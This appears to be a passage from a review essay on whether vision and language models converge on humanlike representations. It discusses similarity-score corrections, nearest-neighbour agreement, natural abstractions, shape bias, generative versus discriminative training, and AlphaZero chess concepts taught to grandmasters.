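Two features of larger models can inflate similarity scores. Their representations contain more numbers, which raises some scores even for unrelated data. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so a deeper model has more chances of a lucky match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures. They repeated the whole comparison on shuffled data to find a threshold t that chance rarely exceeds, and rescaled the real score s:

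corrected score = (s − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if s is below t

The correction turns a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 into 0.2. Afterwards, measures that compare whole representations no longer rose steadily with the language models' ability. The correlation with ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one of these measures, but stayed near 0.85 for the measure of shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are close together but not on how far apart they are.

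Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another vehicle because nothing closer is available. Among millions, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. When they searched 15 million pictures instead of 1,024, the score between vision and language for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The score between vision and language held steady only when the researchers counted the nearest 1% as neighbours, which would be 150,000 pictures out of 15 million.

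Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the disagreement between language and vision models. On ImageNet, longer captions improved agreement up to 100 to 250 words and then made little difference. Language models largely agreed with each other on how to order the pictures within a category, and so did vision models, but the two groups used different orders. Both groups had detailed representations, so they differed in how they organised the details.

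Researchers also disagree about whether better language models still become more like vision models. Koepke and colleagues measured ability with tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found that similarity levelled off for recent models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend continued if the captions were informative. Across 21 language models, the correlation between similarity and a test of general knowledge was 0.66 with careful human-written captions and 0.46 with Wikipedia's. It was still 0.59 after a program shortened the careful captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone can't explain the difference. The similarity score between vision and language models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pictures at a time, so their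 results don't show agreement on fine distinctions.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers haven't settled what the models might be converging on. The models may be converging on people's habits rather than on the world. People decide what to photograph, put it in the middle of the frame and choose which details to mention in a caption. Koepke and colleagues think that overlapping internet data would be enough to produce agreement on broad categories. Huh and colleagues add that many developers try to make AI systems resemble people, which could also make the systems resemble each other.

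*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that the meanings shared by vision and language models reflect subtle distinctions in human judgements. Both explanations predict this. To tell them apart, researchers could train models on recordings that nobody framed or described, such as footage from fixed outdoor cameras, and check whether the same categories appear. For simple features, the resemblance between neurons in mice and units in GoogLeNet is some evidence that human-made data isn't necessary, though it doesn't show that mice would also form categories like "vehicle" or "furniture".

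### Different senses and different goals

The online essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that learners share concepts mainly because the learners themselves are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera would not learn "blue", even if it explored the same world as one with a colour camera. Goals matter too. Honeybees dance to tell each other where to find nectar, but people needed years of study to understand the dance.

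The essay's clearest example is an imaginary game on a six-by-six grid. One program earns points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another earns points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. With enough memory, either program could store a separate rule for each of the 36 squares, but a short program needs categories. The first would probably use "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle", although both see the same grid.

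A defender of the hypothesis replied in a comment on the essay that a learner with a narrow task needs only some of the natural concepts, but one with general abilities would need nearly all of them, whatever its goals. The commenter added that different senses would make agreement harder, but not impossible for a capable learner. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, for example, yet both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. Another commenter suggested putting both programs on the same grid, where each would have to learn the other's categories to predict its moves.

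Wentworth gives a similar answer about missing data. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but they would immediately recognise it as a distinct thing if they moved somewhere snowy. By this standard, a missing concept is evidence against the hypothesis only if the learner has had the data that would reveal it.

These replies make the hypothesis more plausible but also harder to test. An image classifier has a narrow task, so its preference for texture is only weak evidence against natural abstractions, and for the same reason agreement between two models with narrow tasks is only weak evidence for them. The snow example suggests that a better test would measure how quickly a model learns a human category once it sees an example. Training on human similarity judgements usually made models better at learning a category from a single picture, so their original representations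 were not ideally organised for human categories.

### Larger vision models

In 2023, Google researchers trained a vision transformer with 22 billion adjustable weights; the largest earlier one had four billion. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported that the model's reliance on shape versus texture was closer to people's than any earlier model's. *VFA* (2024) found a similar trend in the range of detail, from coarse to fine, that models rely on. People rely on a range of about one octave, in which the finest patterns repeat twice as often across a picture as the coarsest. Larger models came closer to this range, and a line drawn through the results reached it at about 31 billion weights. Nobody had tested a model of that size, so the trend might stop before then.

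However, the much smaller ResNet-50 trained on simulated infant vision also has a strong shape bias, so a model doesn't need to be large to have one. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found no clear relationship between the size of a vision-language model's language component and its shape bias, and the largest models did not have the strongest bias. Size had also made almost no difference to agreement with human similarity judgements.

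Comparisons with the brain are less encouraging. Linsley and colleagues argue in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) that networks built for higher performance have become worse models of the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing important for recognising objects. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) makes the claim more generally. This is compatible with a rising shape bias, because shape bias depends only on a network's final answers, which can become more humanlike while the activity that leads to them becomes less like the brain's.

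### Learning labels or learning what pictures look like

Networks can be trained to predict a picture's label (discriminative training) or to learn which pictures are likely to occur (generative training). Studies comparing the two usually use networks that also differ in design or data. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one design and varies only the balance between the two goals.

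This is possible because a classifier's scores contain two kinds of information. Suppose a network gives a picture a score of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The probability of "cat" is e² / (e² + e⁰), or 88%. If both scores rise by 3, the probability stays at 88%, but the sum e⁵ + e³ is about 20 times as large as e² + e⁰. Generative training treats this sum as a measure of how likely the picture is. A setting called α controls the balance between discriminative and generative training, from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative).

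The table shows the approximate α at which networks came closest to people on six tests.

| What the test compares | Most humanlike α |
|---|---|
| Parts of a picture that help to identify the object | 0.3 |
| How glossy a surface looks | 0.5 |
| Errors on distorted pictures | 0.5–0.6 |
| Shape against texture, with accuracy also considered | 0.5–0.6 |
| Similarity of distorted image patches | 0.6 |
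| How much people disagree about a picture's label | 0.8 |

A mixture did best on every test, but for some tests this was almost inevitable, because a purely generative network doesn't learn to assign labels and so can't be expected to name objects as people do. Shape bias kept rising past an even mixture as training became more generative, and reached about 0.7 in the best mixed networks. The test with distorted patches is better evidence for a middle position, because it compares representations and doesn't require labels. The network with α at 0.6 had the highest score for judging which of two patches looked more like the original. On a related test of whether people would notice a distortion at all, it scored 57.5%, slightly below the best ordinary classifier's 58.4%.

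Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that generative training favours shape because a small patch of fur may be enough to predict a label, but a picture has to make sense as a whole to be likely. Blur could also be part of the explanation. They cite Wolff and colleagues, who found that removing fine detail from a classifier's input reproduces some of the advantage of generative models. This fits the results of training on simulated infant vision.

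### Chess concepts that people lacked

A better model could also discover useful concepts that people don't have. Chess is a good place to look for them, because programs play it better than people do. AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without human supervision. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero and concluded that some of its knowledge may go beyond what people know about chess.

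They then tested whether people could learn these concepts by giving four top grandmasters positions chosen as typical examples. The grandmasters got better at solving such positions, so a concept can be new even to the best human players without being too difficult for them. If this is true more widely, some of the unfamiliar concepts at the far end of Olah's curve may be ones that people haven't encountered yet but could learn from the right examples.

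Four players are too few to show how many people could learn such concepts, and practice alone can improve performance on similar positions. AlphaZero and the grandmasters also play the same game with the same goal, so the result doesn't refute the argument that different senses and goals lead to different concepts. Radiologists and a network that predicts race from X-rays have much less in common, and researchers would have to identify the cue the network uses before they could try to teach it.
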